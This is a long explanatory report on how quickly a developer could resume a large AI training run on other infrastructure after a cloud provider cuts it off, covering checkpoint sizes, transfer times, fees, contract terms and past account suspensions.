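# Restarting an interrupted large AI training run on different infrastructure: obstacles and time lost

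## What does a training run need, and what does a cutoff remove?

Training a large AI model means running one program across thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Some developers own the data centers that house these chips, while others rent access from a cloud provider, a company that operates the machines. A provider can suspend a customer's account or end the contract while the program is still running. Such a cutoff stops the training run immediately. A developer that still has the right files can load them on other machines and resume the run, but how long that takes is an open question.

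There seems to be no public account of a developer losing its machines midway through a frontier run (one at the scale of the most capable current models) and finishing it elsewhere. Estimating the time lost therefore means adding up the time needed to get the files out, find new machines, adapt the software, and check that the model still learns as it did before. Developers have timed some of these steps for other purposes, but the times for the rest have to be inferred.

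### The training cycle and the cluster

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training starts from random weights and repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In each cycle, the program reads a new portion of text, called the global batch, and the model predicts each next token in it. The program compares these predictions with the real text and works out, for every weight, which small change would have reduced the error. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts all the weights.

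The chips that do this arithmetic are called accelerators, and they include Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A single accelerator would need thousands of years to complete a frontier run, and the model would not fit in its memory. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 GPUs at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to the paper, GPT-3 and PaLM, two language models from the early 2020s, each took up close to a terabyte of GPU memory, while each of DeepSeek's GPUs held 40 gigabytes.

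So the developer has to divide the work, and large runs combine several ways of doing this. Groups of accelerators can each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch (data parallelism). The model's layers can sit on different accelerators, with the batch passing from one to the next (pipeline parallelism). Several accelerators can split the arithmetic of a single layer (tensor parallelism). Many recent models also contain "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few are used for each token, and these can sit on different accelerators too. Engineers choose the combination, called the run's parallelism layout, to suit their cluster.

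All of these schemes require the accelerators to exchange results constantly over a fast network called the interconnect. One slow machine can hold up hundreds of others. The constant exchange also makes location important. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on regulating AI through the companies that supply its computing power, that large training runs need chips in the same physical place, at least with 2024 technology. A developer that loses 20,000 accelerators in one facility therefore needs another cluster, and can't simply rent a few hundred accelerators from each of fifty companies.

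### Checkpoints

With so many parts, breakdowns are routine, and An and colleagues call slow machines and hardware failures "common occurrences rather than outliers" in this kind of work. Faults in the links between neighboring GPUs made up about 43% of the GPU errors they logged over a year. Some failures were silent memory errors that the hardware's own error correction missed, and these made the model's error rate rise sharply or kept the model from improving at all.

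An interrupted run can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the program needs to continue. The checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state, which is the running averages and high-precision copies that the optimizer keeps for each weight and uses to update it. It also holds smaller items, such as the number of updates so far and the position in the training data, which keeps the resumed program from repeating or skipping text. For a frontier model, a checkpoint takes up tens of terabytes, nearly all of it weights and optimizer state.

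DeepSeek's system saved a checkpoint about every five minutes. The GPUs copied their state into the ordinary memory of the machines that housed them, and those machines wrote it to the cluster's file system in the background, each at more than 10 gibibytes a second. The write took a few seconds and training went on in the meantime. Loading took a few seconds as well. When a part failed, An and colleagues report, the run lost only the last five minutes of progress. (Finding the faulty part and restarting the program takes extra time, which that figure leaves out.)

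This number doesn't apply to a cutoff, because it assumes the same cluster comes back minus a few broken machines, with the same interconnect and parallelism layout. It also assumes the checkpoint files are still available. DeepSeek's checkpoints went to nearly 200 storage servers that shared a network with the GPUs, a sensible arrangement for speed. DeepSeek ran that cluster itself, but if a tenant used the same arrangement, the company that controls the accelerators would also control the only recent copies of the model.

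### A reference run

The reference run is an invented example with fixed numbers, used to make the quantities easier to follow. Its model has 2 trillion weights, of which 200 billion are active for any one token. The rest belong to experts that are inactive for that token. The model trains on 50 trillion tokens. The cluster has 20,000 accelerators, and each sustains 400 trillion operations a second, including time spent waiting on the network.

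A standard approximation puts the cost of training at six operations per active weight per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out the corrections. That gives

6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A cluster of 20,000 accelerators, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total. A training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations would take the cluster 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, and would take a single accelerator about 4,750 years.

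By the cutoff on day 50, the model has been trained on about 29 trillion tokens, 58% of the total, and the developer has used a million accelerator-days. The training run would have finished after another 37 days on the old cluster.

The reference run's size, 6 × 10²⁵ operations, seems realistic. Developers mostly keep such figures secret, but in December 2026 the chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, stated that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These include some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The reference run uses 60% of that number of operations.

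The match is only approximate, for two reasons. First, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and points out that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. The reference run covers only the first stage, pretraining on text, so by that measure it is larger than many of the Claude models in question. Second, "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter under the same post, thinks that Anthropic's biggest models probably went over 10²⁶, and he guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the one it plans to start in January 2027. That is an outsider's guess, but if it is roughly right, the largest runs are now about 25 times the size of the reference run and need far bigger clusters to finish in a reasonable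 time.

Anthropic also may not be typical. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it has no access to their numbers. A competitor's model of similar ability may well have taken more compute. The reference run is best treated as a substantial frontier run of 2026, well short of the largest.

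### Why a provider would cut off a developer

Interest in this question comes largely from AI governance. Heim and colleagues argue that governments could regulate frontier AI partly through cloud providers, which would secure the models on their machines, record who uses how much computing power, verify what customers report, and deny service to customers that break the rules. These could be the provider's own terms of service or government rules, which a developer might break by training a model above some size without notifying the authorities or after a regulator has refused it a license.

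Heim and colleagues rate revoking a customer's access as "highly feasible", since providers control the hardware and already do this routinely. Acting against one particular model is harder, and they judged it impossible in 2024 unless the provider could see the customer's code or data. The milder steps they list are slowing access, stopping only the job that causes concern, reducing the customer's share of machines, and imposing a fine. If a provider took away half the reference run's accelerators on day 50, and the engineers could rearrange the work to fit on the rest, the remaining 37 days would become about 74, but the run would not have to move to other infrastructure.

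Full denial stops the customer only on that provider's machines. Heim and colleagues see the same problem at the level of countries, and say that their scheme depends on many governments adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest. The effect of a cutoff therefore depends on how long it takes to move. A developer that can resume training within a week is only inconvenienced, but one that needs six months may lose its place among the leading companies, and the threat of a cutoff might be enough to make it comply. A regulator who wants a pause long enough to investigate something also needs to know how long a move would take.

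Cutoffs can also happen by mistake. In June 2026 the hosting company Railway, a large Google Cloud customer, accused Google Cloud of "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status". *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) reports that a major outage followed. Railway says it lost all service without warning. This is its side of the story, and it was not training a frontier model, but a provider would use the same kind of account suspension to cut off an AI developer.

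*Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had halted some of its own runs, and Fortune (2026) described pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic soon afterwards. These pauses differ from a cutoff because the developer picks the moment, saves a checkpoint and keeps its files. The developer also decides how long to stay paused, so the length of these pauses doesn't show how long a forced move would take.

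### What the developer loses

Cutoffs differ in what they remove and how soon. The provider may shut off the computers and leave the storage open, so the customer can still read its files but can't run anything. It may block both. Or it may give notice, and everything works until a fixed date. The table compares the first two kinds, which are abrupt, with an ordinary hardware failure.

| Needed to resume | Hardware failure | Computers lost, storage open | Computers and storage lost |
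|---|---|---|---|
| Saved state (checkpoint) | Stays | Stays, but has to move | Gone, except for copies held elsewhere |
| Training data | Stays | Stays, but has to move | Gone, except for copies held elsewhere |
| Position in the data | In the checkpoint | In the checkpoint | Only as recent as the surviving checkpoint |
| Code and settings | Stay | Stay | Stay if the developer keeps them elsewhere |
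| Accelerators | All but the broken ones stay | Gone | Gone |
| Interconnect | Stays, apart from broken links | Gone | Gone |
| Fast storage beside the accelerators | Stays | Readable, but in the wrong place | Gone |
| Staff | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The entries for code and staff slightly overstate what the developer keeps. Its engineers know the model, but the engineers who know the cluster work for the provider and stay there. Much of the code's tuning was also done for the machines it last ran on.

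A cutoff is far less disruptive when the developer has notice. When DeepSeek's cluster needed machines for something else, its scheduling software sent a running job a signal. The job saved a checkpoint, reported that it was ready to stop, and later continued from that point. A developer with enough notice can do the same on a larger scale, copying its files out and looking for a new cluster while training continues on the old one. How much notice developers get, and what they can finish in that time, varies a good deal.

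If the developer loses the computers without warning but can still reach the storage, the reference run loses the work done since its last completed save. With saves as frequent as DeepSeek's, that is about five minutes out of 50 days. Any data still being written from the machines' memory to storage is lost too. The model is safe, but the developer still has to move it and find somewhere to run it.

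Losing both is much worse. The developer has to restart from its latest off-site copy, a checkpoint stored where the provider can't block access to it, so the time lost depends on whether and how often it made such copies before the cutoff. (Whether the provider may lawfully keep the other files depends on the contract.) On a new cluster of the same speed, each day of training since that copy takes a day to repeat. If the copy is a week old, the reference run goes back to day 43 and repeats 140,000 accelerator-days of work. If there is no copy, the run starts over, and the developer needs the full 87 days again once it has found a cluster and the data to train on.

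## How large are the checkpoint and the data, and how long do they take to move?

Before training can resume elsewhere, the new cluster needs a checkpoint and some training data. Transfer time depends on their size and the speed of the connection, and a developer can estimate both in advance. The reference run's checkpoint is about 28 terabytes, which a fast private link between two clouds can move in under an hour. Most of the training data can follow later.

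### Checkpoint size

Most large models train with an optimizer called Adam or a close relative of it. Its two running averages for each weight, one of the recent corrections and one of their squares, normally take 4 bytes each. The program also holds the weight itself twice. Accelerators do most of their arithmetic on a 2-byte working copy, which is faster to handle, but a single update is often too small to change a number stored that coarsely. The optimizer therefore applies its updates to a separate 4-byte copy. The total is

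4 (precise copy) + 8 (two averages) + 2 (working copy) = 14 bytes per weight.

*TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, also gives 14 bytes per parameter. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on trimming checkpoints, says a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the model stored at 2 bytes per parameter.

Some systems don't save the working copy, since it is only a rounded version of the precise one. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI that rebuilds the working copy on loading, which leaves 12 bytes per weight. One checkpoint in the paper, for a model with 166.7 billion weights, took up 1,863.33 gibibytes, or about 2 terabytes. That is within 0.04 gibibytes of what 12 bytes per weight predicts, and the difference includes all the smaller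 items. These items take up somewhat more space for video models. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the checkpoint system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, mentions a buffer of data waiting for processing. The buffer reached 20 gigabytes in text-to-video training, which is still small next to the weights and averages.

A checkpoint stores every expert, including those inactive for a given token, so the reference run's checkpoint is 28 terabytes with the working copy of the weights and 24 terabytes without it. A model that took the same compute to train but had no inactive experts would have 200 billion weights and a checkpoint a tenth as large.

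Lower precision shrinks the files. *M+Adam* (2026) gives a total of 8 bytes per weight when the two averages take 2 bytes each and a copy of the weight takes 4. The optimizer it proposes needs 7 bytes, with the weight stored in 1 byte and three averages in 2 bytes each. An 8-bit version of Adam fits both averages into 2 bytes, according to *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025). Adding a 4-byte copy of the weight makes 6 bytes, and the reference run's checkpoint would then be 12 terabytes. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, also saves space by keeping one running average for most weights instead of two.

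The sizes in the table are calculated from the 12-byte and 14-byte figures, except the 2.0 terabytes for the Allen Institute's smallest model, which was measured. A developer that stored its averages at lower precision would have smaller files. The two largest Allen Institute models were run only in short speed tests, one of them nine updates long.

| Model | Weights | At 12 bytes | At 14 bytes |
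|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, measured checkpoint | 166.7 billion | 2.0 TB | 2.3 TB |
| ByteDance text model | 405 billion | 4.9 TB | 5.7 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 8.1 TB | 9.4 TB |
| Allen Institute, speed test | 1.2 trillion | 14.4 TB | 16.8 TB |
| Reference run | 2 trillion | 24 TB | 28 TB |
| Allen Institute, nine-update test | 2.38 trillion | 28.6 TB | 33.3 TB |

### Training data

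Text is compact. Developers usually convert it into tokens before training and store each token as a number, which takes 2 bytes if the vocabulary has at most 65,536 tokens and usually 4 bytes if it is larger. At those sizes, the reference run's 50 trillion tokens take up 100 to 200 terabytes, and the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek-V3 trained on would take up 30 to 59 terabytes. A reference run that stops on day 50 has only about 21 trillion tokens left to read, or 85 terabytes at most. The developer will eventually want the data the run has already read, but not urgently.

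Images and video are much bulkier. An hour of video compressed to 5 megabits a second is 2.25 gigabytes, so 2.2 million hours come to about 5 petabytes (5,000 terabytes). The examples below assume a large video collection of 5 petabytes, which is not any developer's actual figure.

Reinforcement learning also needs other kinds of files. A coding task may come with a software image, which packages an operating system, the program the model has to repair, and the tests that grade the result. At an average of 5 gigabytes each, 20,000 such images would total 100 terabytes, though images often share most of their contents and would then take up much less space. Some tasks also depend on running services, such as a mock website or a database, which engineers have to set up again at the new location even after the files are copied.

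### Transfer time

Network speeds are in bits and file sizes in bytes, and a byte is 8 bits, so

time = 8 × bytes / (line speed × efficiency).

Efficiency is the share of the advertised speed that the files actually get, after addressing overhead, retries and uneven flow. The examples assume 70%. For the reference checkpoint on a line of 100 gigabits a second, this gives

8 × 28 × 10¹² / (100 × 10⁹ × 0.7) = 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes.

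| What moves | Size | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s | 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights alone | 4 TB | 13 hours | 1.3 hours | 8 minutes |
| Reference checkpoint | 28 TB | 3.7 days | 8.9 hours | 53 minutes |
| Tokens left after day 50 | 85 TB | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |
| All 50 trillion tokens | 200 TB | 26 days | 2.6 days | 6.3 hours |
| Video collection | 5 PB | 1.8 years | 66 days | 6.6 days |

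The assumed 70% may be pessimistic for a private line. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertises that a link of 500 megabits a second moves about 160 terabytes a month. The formula gives 162 terabytes in 30 days at full efficiency and 113 at 70%, so Amazon's figure implies almost no overhead. Even a checkpoint for 10 trillion weights, five times the reference run's, would take only 4.4 hours to move at 100 gigabits a second.

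Sending only the weights would save more than three days at 1 gigabit a second, but resuming without the optimizer's averages can cause "large spikes or noisy updates", according to *LLMTailor*. Leaving out the working copy is safer because the new cluster can rebuild it exactly, and this reduces the transfer by 4 terabytes.

### Getting a fast link

Until recently, the wait for a line between cloud providers could be far longer than the transfer. Google Cloud says a customer that orders a physical connection to another provider, at 10 or 100 gigabits a second, waits one to four weeks. Microsoft says private connections between clouds could take "weeks or months to implement and manage". If a developer had no such line on day 50, the wait for one would have been hundreds of times longer than the transfer.

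In 2026 the big cloud providers began building connections between their clouds in advance and renting out shares of them. AWS made its links to Google generally available in April (AWS, 2026), and Google Cloud says they take minutes to set up, at speeds from 1 to 100 gigabits a second. In August, AWS added a preview of links to Microsoft's Azure and listed its links to Oracle as generally available (AWS, 2026). Microsoft promises up to 100 gigabits a second once the Azure link leaves preview.

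These links are available only in some regions. InfoQ (2026) reported that the AWS–Google service covered five pairs of regions at its April launch and that the Azure preview began in four AWS regions. A cluster in another region must first send its files across the provider's own network. Any provider can adopt the specification, but a developer moving to a smaller company that hasn't adopted it must order a physical line or use the public internet.

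Quotas also limit the speed. By default, AWS allows an account two links to each other provider, though customers can request increases to some quotas. Google Cloud allows one link per project in each region. Two links of 100 gigabits a second would cut the transfer time for the video collection from 6.6 days to 3.3, but the second might have to go through another Google project or region. These times also assume that the developer's accounts with both providers still work, and after a cutoff the old provider may not permit the transfer at all.

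### Storage, checks and disks

A link can't carry data faster than storage can read it. At 70% efficiency, a line of 100 gigabits a second moves 8.75 gigabytes a second. Wan and colleagues found that ByteDance's storage originally read a single file at 400 megabytes a second. They raised this to between 2 and 3 gigabytes a second by reading several parts of the file at once. Copying the reference checkpoint one file at a time would take about three hours at 2.5 gigabytes a second, and 19 hours at the original speed.

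The remedy is to read many files in parallel, which is easy in ByteDance's system because every accelerator writes its own files. The company's storage can deliver 10 terabytes a second in total, more than a thousand times what the link can carry. DeepSeek's cluster should be similar. It has nearly 200 storage servers with two network cards each, according to An and colleagues, and if those cards run at the surrounding network's 200 gigabits a second, their combined limit is also close to 10 terabytes a second. Storage built to feed a training cluster is therefore unlikely to slow the transfer. Older files may be slower to read, since ByteDance, for example, moves aging checkpoints from solid-state drives to hard disks. An off-site copy in cheap archive storage could be slower still.

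The new cluster then has to load the files into its accelerators. ByteDance's 405-billion-weight model took 129 seconds to load onto 8,960 GPUs. If loading time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the reference run would need about 11 minutes. This is a rough guess, because loading time doesn't depend only on the number of weights. Wan and colleagues also report that an image model with 7 billion weights took 266 seconds to load onto 1,488 GPUs.

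The developer should also check that the files arrived intact. Developers usually do this by computing a checksum, a short number derived from every byte of a file, at both ends and comparing the two. One machine reading 2.5 gigabytes a second would take about three hours to check 28 terabytes, but 20 such machines would take less than ten minutes. The software can also check each file as it arrives, which adds very little to the total time.

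For very large collections on slow lines, shipping disks can be faster. Suppose filling the disks, sending them by courier and copying the files off takes ten days. In that time, a line of 10 gigabits a second moves about 756 terabytes, and one of 100 gigabits a second moves about 7.6 petabytes. Of the examples in the table, only the video collection would be worth shipping, and only if the developer can't get the faster line. A tenant normally can't bring its own drives into the provider's data center, so it would need the provider's cooperation and its shipping service.

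### Transfer fees

Cloud providers usually charge for data that leaves their network. Classmethod's *AWS Interconnect*, a price comparison, lists Google's rates for sending stored files over the internet as $0.12 per gibibyte at first, falling to $0.08 above 10 tebibytes. Sending the reference checkpoint at these rates would cost about $2,400. Sending it over one of the physical private connections, at $0.02 per gibibyte, would cost about $520. AWS bills its new links to other clouds by the hour rather than by the gigabyte, at $12.33 for a local link of 10 gigabits a second. Moving the checkpoint over that link takes nine billed hours and costs $111, plus whatever the other provider charges for its side.

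These sums hardly matter to a frontier developer. The reference cluster costs $40,000 an hour at an assumed rent of $2 per accelerator-hour, so $2,400 would rent it for less than four minutes. Only the video collection is expensive to move, at about $370,000 over the internet.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all waive or refund internet transfer fees for customers who leave, but they designed these offers for planned departures:

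- **Amazon:** The waiver is open to customers everywhere, as Stormacq wrote on the company's blog. The customer has to move all its data off AWS, or all of it off one AWS service. AWS also requires an account "in good standing" and asks customers who transfer more than 500 terabytes a month to get in touch. When the offer was new, The Stack reported that customers had 60 days to leave after approval, and that the waiver excluded Amazon's dedicated lines and shipping devices.
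- **Google:** The customer has to move everything out and end its agreement, according to Google Cloud. Filing the Google Cloud exit notice may end the agreement automatically after 44 days. An older Google Cloud form, from 2024, required a start date at least 30 days after the application.
- **Microsoft:** Customers arrange a credit through Azure's support staff, under the terms in Microsoft's *Now available* (2024).

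A developer with an interrupted frontier run would pay the $2,400 fee rather than wait 30 days to avoid it. The waiver also requires an account in good standing, which might exclude customers whose accounts Amazon has suspended, even though they would need it most.

European law is making transfer fees even less important. The EU Data Act limits charges for switching providers to the provider's direct costs and bans them from January 12, 2027, according to Penningtons Law's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. Google goes further than the act requires by offering a free service for moving data between its cloud and others, according to Computer Weekly. Providers may still charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, which could be far larger than any transfer fee for a developer that has committed to years of accelerator rental.

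### Starting before all the data arrives

Training can resume once the whole checkpoint and the first part of the data have arrived. The reference run reads about 6.7 million tokens a second. At 4 bytes a token, that is 27 megabytes (0.2 gigabits) a second, which even Amazon's 500-megabit link could carry. A full day of training uses 2.3 terabytes, which takes about four minutes to move at 100 gigabits a second and 44 minutes at 10. The developer can send the checkpoint first, then a day's worth of tokens, and start the run while the rest arrives. The files needed to start would be in place after about an hour at 100 gigabits a second and ten hours at 10.

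In principle, the first update needs far less than a day's data. The largest global batch Tao and colleagues used was about 67 million tokens, or 268 megabytes at 4 bytes per token. Starting with so little data would be risky, because any interruption in the transfer would leave 20,000 accelerators idle.

The data also has to arrive in the order the program will read it. A run typically draws on several sources, such as web pages and code, in set proportions. The saved state that Wan and colleagues describe includes those proportions, the locations of the source files and how far the program has read into each source. The first shipment therefore has to contain the next portion of every source, and engineers have to point the program to the new file locations. If the program picks text at random from the whole collection during the run, the developer has to work out the upcoming order in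 advance or wait for all the data to arrive.

Video leaves less spare bandwidth. If the run reads the 5-petabyte collection evenly over 87 days, it uses 57 terabytes a day, or 5.3 gigabits a second. A 10-gigabit-a-second line at 70% efficiency carries 7 gigabits a second, slightly more than the run needs. With a 1-gigabit-a-second line at the same efficiency, the accelerators would be idle almost 90% of the time.

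## Can a provider withhold the stored weights, and what is lost if it does?

A developer can move the reference checkpoint over a fast link in under an hour, but only if the old provider still lets it read the stored files. The big cloud companies' standard terms often don't require the provider to allow this. A developer without access still owns the weights, but it could lose up to all 50 days of training, depending on what it copied elsewhere.

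### Owning the weights and reaching them

Cloud customers generally keep ownership of their files under their contracts. The AWS customer agreement (2026) gives AWS no rights to customers' content except to use it in running the service. Google Cloud customers likewise keep the intellectual property in their data. CoreWeave, which rents GPU clusters to AI developers, states in its *Terms of Service* (2022) that everything a customer creates on its machines counts as customer data. Customer data thus includes the checkpoints a run produces as well as the text the developer uploaded.

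Suspending a customer's account can block access to the stored weights as well as the accelerators, because the provider's software checks the account before letting anyone read files on the provider's disks. AWS may suspend "any portion or all of the Services", which include storage. Neither AWS's nor Google's suspension clause requires the provider to keep storage accessible.

A developer can go to court to get its property back, but standard contracts limit the damages it could win. AWS accepts no liability for the value of a customer's content, and caps most other damages at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. If the developer had bought only 50 days on the reference cluster, that cap would be $48 million at the rent assumed earlier, and the exclusions might leave it with far less. Both companies make backups the customer's responsibility.

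### What encryption protects

Encrypting checkpoints doesn't stop a provider from withholding them. AWS tells customers that "you control who has access" to their data, but that is a promise about secrecy. If a developer encrypts its checkpoints with a key that only it holds, the provider can't read them or usefully pass them on to anyone else. However, the developer needs both the key and the file to load a checkpoint, and the provider still holds the file.

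Encryption can make recovery harder. Customers often keep their keys in the provider's own key-management service, where software on the cluster can fetch them automatically. A suspension may block that service too. If it does, a developer that encrypted its off-site copy of the weights with one of those keys can't decrypt it unless it also kept a copy of the key outside the provider's control.

### The standard terms

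The table compares the published terms of five providers. CoreWeave's terms date from 2022, Oracle's come from a 2023 agreement for its Bahamas company, and Microsoft's are its standard terms as of 2025. Large customers also negotiate their own contracts, which can be very different.

| Provider | Main grounds for suspension | Retrieval after the contract ends | Deletion | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
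| Amazon | Security risk, possible liability, fraud, material breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | 30 days | No fixed date, but not within the 30 days | No retrieval period if Amazon ends the contract for cause or at a government's request, or if bills are unpaid |
| Google | Threat to its systems, suspected intrusion, legal duty, breach of use rules, late payment | Recovery period of up to 30 days | Within 180 days | Customer has to ask for its data before the term ends |
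| Microsoft | Security, unpaid bills, breach of use rules | 90 days, in an account with limited functions | Within a further 90 days | May delete without a retrieval period if the cause of a suspension lasts 60 days |
| Oracle | Security threat, illegal use, breach of use rules, false payment details | 60 days | After the 60 days | Law may require Oracle to keep the data |
| CoreWeave | Non-payment, late payment, outdated payment details, breach of terms on reserved machines | Recovery period of up to 30 days | Within 180 days of the customer's instruction | May delete an account for non-payment; customer has to export before the term ends |

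A developer has plenty of time to copy its checkpoint if the provider ends the contract with notice. AWS and Google can each end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. If AWS gave that notice on day 50, the reference run could continue until day 80, a week before its planned end, and the developer would then have another 30 days to retrieve its files. Even a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the checkpoint within four days.

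Suspension for breach is much worse. AWS can suspend an account as soon as it gives notice. If the problem remains after 30 days, or can't be remedied, AWS can end the contract immediately, and the 30-day retrieval period then doesn't apply. A developer could therefore lose access to its storage on day 50 and never regain it. AWS can also terminate immediately, again with no retrieval period, to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which seems to include requests made without a court order.

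A data-processing clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Return or Deletion of Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract wording, gives AWS customers 90 days to retrieve data instead of 30, but it has similar gaps. AWS can refuse retrieval if the law or a government order forbids it, or if it could expose AWS to liability. The clause is also subject to the main agreement, so a customer with unpaid bills might not benefit from it.

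Google Cloud normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy before suspending it. A day is enough to move the whole checkpoint at 10 gigabits a second. At 1 gigabit a second, the developer could copy out only about 7.6 terabytes, enough for the 4-terabyte working copy of the weights but not for the optimizer state. Google can also suspend a customer immediately for breaching a separate list of restrictions, one of which is a ban on violating the acceptable use policy, so the developer can't count on having the 24 hours.

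It is unclear whether Google must return a customer's data during a suspension. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* lets customers instruct the company to return their data during the contract term, which includes periods of suspension. A suspended developer could therefore argue that Google has to return its checkpoint. But the deletion clause sets no deadline for the return, and it gives a recovery period of "up to 30 days", which Google could shorten. Access to customer data generally ends when the contract does.

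Google has since updated its terms to let it suspend some customers before any bill is late, if it reasonably sees a risk that they won't pay. The update, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026) detected on September 3, also widened Google's grounds for ending a contract immediately.

Oracle (2023) makes the clearest promise to a suspended customer. It says Oracle will keep the customer's content available throughout a suspension, as it existed on the suspension date, and will where possible suspend only the part of the service that caused the problem. After the contract ends, customers have 60 days to retrieve their content. The agreement defines the service period to include one that ends early, so those 60 days seem to apply even when Oracle terminates for breach. Under these terms, the reference run would lose its machines and its last few minutes of work, but the developer could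 still copy out the checkpoint.

### What large developers negotiate

Two contracts that CoreWeave published in US securities filings show how much a large customer can change. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, CoreWeave can suspend service only in a few situations:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it;
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand;
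- the two companies have agreed on a planned outage;
- an event outside CoreWeave's control prevents it from providing the service;
- OpenAI leaves undisputed bills unpaid after a warning.

CoreWeave must also tell OpenAI the cause immediately, unless the law forbids it, and help OpenAI challenge a court or law enforcement order. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or against the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave can seek compensation for claims against it but can't end the contract for that reason.

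A contract like OpenAI's would limit the denial of service that Heim and colleagues propose, because CoreWeave could hardly cut off a developer by enforcing its own use policy. A regulator would probably have to issue a binding order.

If either company ends the contract, the service continues for a transition period, and CoreWeave has to give at least two weeks' notice of when it will stop. The published version redacts the period's minimum length and a condition that applies when OpenAI hasn't paid. Two weeks would take the reference run from day 50 to day 64 and give the developer ample time to copy its files. After that, OpenAI shouldn't expect CoreWeave to hold a backup, because the contract requires CoreWeave to remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before passing the servers to anyone else.

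CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives weaker protection. It lets CoreWeave restrict access at its "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, for the security of its systems, or to comply with a government demand. CoreWeave can also delete Meta's account for non-payment. A recovery period follows the end of the contract, but its length is hidden in the published version, and Meta is responsible for exporting its data before then.

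The published terms for ordinary customers apply to a developer that hasn't negotiated anything better. A particular frontier developer may have done so, so the published terms don't settle what would happen to it.

### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act has given customers in Europe a right to switch cloud providers since September 12, 2025. Under Article 25, a provider can require no more than two months' notice. It must then keep the service running and help with the move during a transition of up to 30 days, which it can extend to as much as seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

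These rules suit a business that has decided to leave its provider. The notice period and a normal transition add up to about three months, slightly longer than the entire reference run. The customer can export its files earlier if it still has access to them.

CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* (2025) applies the rules narrowly. A customer can leave after two months' notice but still owes every fee for the full term of its order. If the developer had committed to the reference cluster for a year and left after 50 days, it would still owe about $300 million. CoreWeave also excludes any service it has customized for the customer, which could easily include a cluster of 20,000 accelerators, although a court might not accept such a broad exclusion.

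The act probably does little for a developer whose provider cuts it off for breach of contract. The right to switch starts when the customer gives notice, and the switching rules don't stop a provider from suspending an account or ending a contract on other legal grounds. A suspended customer still has a contract, so it could give notice to switch and demand its data, but this seems untested. After termination, it would have to argue that the act's retrieval period still applies. A government order is harder to overcome, because the right to switch doesn't entitle a customer to anything that sanctions or a court order forbid the provider to supply.

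### What happened in past cutoffs

None of the known cases involves a frontier training run, but they give some idea of how providers treat stored data and how long customers take to recover.

On January 9, 2021, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the next day because Parler had not removed posts encouraging violence. Amazon promised to preserve the data and help Parler move it. On January 21, a federal judge refused Parler's request to restore the service. The site returned on February 15, five weeks after the suspension. Its main difficulty seems to have been finding companies willing to host it, and an AI developer with a bad reputation might have the same problem. But Parler needed only ordinary servers, which are far easier to find than 20,000 linked accelerators.

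Microsoft withheld Nayara Energy's data when it suspended the company's services in 2025, according to Nayara. The EU had sanctioned Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on July 18. Four days later, Microsoft cut off services including its email. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying it had lost access to its own data despite having paid for its licenses. Microsoft restored the services after about eight days, so the case doesn't show how long a move to another provider would have taken. Nayara could also use a different email service in the meantime, but a training run can't continue without its weights.

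In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military, after the Guardian reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit apparently got its data out first. According to the Guardian, it held as much as 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands and moved them out of the country within days of the August article, seven weeks before Microsoft acted. That is nearly 300 times the size of the reference checkpoint. At 70% efficiency, a single 100-gigabit-per-second line would take more than ten days to move that much data, so the unit probably had more capacity or moved less. The unit had warning from the article, which a developer might not get, and unlike a developer, it didn't need to keep thousands of accelerators working together.

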